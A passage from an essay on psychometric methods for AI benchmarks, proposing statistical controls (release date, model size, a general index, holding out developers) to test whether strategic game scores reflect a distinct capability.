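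The study's other checks are more useful. AI judges scored some of the tasks and fixed formulas scored others. Each group of tasks produced a single factor when analyzed separately, so the judges' shared tastes can't explain the whole result. In another test, models rated 1,862 creative responses that people had already rated. A model's creativity score predicted how closely its ratings agreed with people's, with a partial correlation of 0.34 after controlling for reasoning and knowledge tests. This is the kind of evidence needed to show a separate trait, because the creativity score improved a prediction about a new task. But noise in the control tests could account for some of that correlation.

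### The same tests for strategic scores

No published study seems to have put strategic scores through all of these controls. A researcher could start by fitting each game's scores with the equation

score = b₀ + b₁ × date + b₂ × log(size) + b₃ × general index + remainder,

and then correlating the remainders from different games. Size would have to be left out for most leading models, though a good general index should capture much of its effect.

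The first step requires only the models' release dates. If release date accounted for 40 percent of the variance in both chess and checkers ratings on Game Arena, their correlation of 0.66 would fall to (0.66 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 0.43. If it accounted for 66 percent, the correlation would fall to zero. The real share is probably fairly low, since most of the models are recent.

Noise in the general index can leave a false link between games, as explained earlier, but a researcher can work out how poor the index would have to be to explain the whole leftover correlation. If games a and b correlate at r_ab with each other and at r_ac and r_bc with the index, the answer is

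c = √(r_ac r_bc / r_ab),

where c is the correlation between the index and general capability itself. A leftover correlation is real only if the index does better than c. For *GENSTRAT*'s comparison with LMArena, c is the 0.74 given earlier, and for creativity and the broader index it is 0.77. Neither value is so low that a defender of general capability couldn't accept it. A study in which c came out at 0.5 would be much more convincing, because few people would believe that a broad index measures general capability that badly.

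The next test is to predict the scores of models left out of the fit. *GENSTRAT* made predictions only for models it had already rated. A stricter test would leave out all of one developer's models at a time, so that a model's close relatives couldn't help to predict its scores. The researcher would forecast those models' bargaining scores from the general index alone, then from the index and chess together, and compare the errors. Kearns's method of predicting the best models from weaker ones would be a useful addition, since people mostly want forecasts for models stronger than any they have tested.

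A strategic factor could pass all of these tests and still result from how developers train their models. If some developers buy a wide range of game environments for training and others buy none, the first group's models will score higher on chess, poker and bargaining than the second group's, even when the models are matched on date, size and general capability. The pattern would also hold for a developer left out of the fit, provided it too bought either a wide range of games or none. Only training experiments like those described earlier can show whether the skills are linked.
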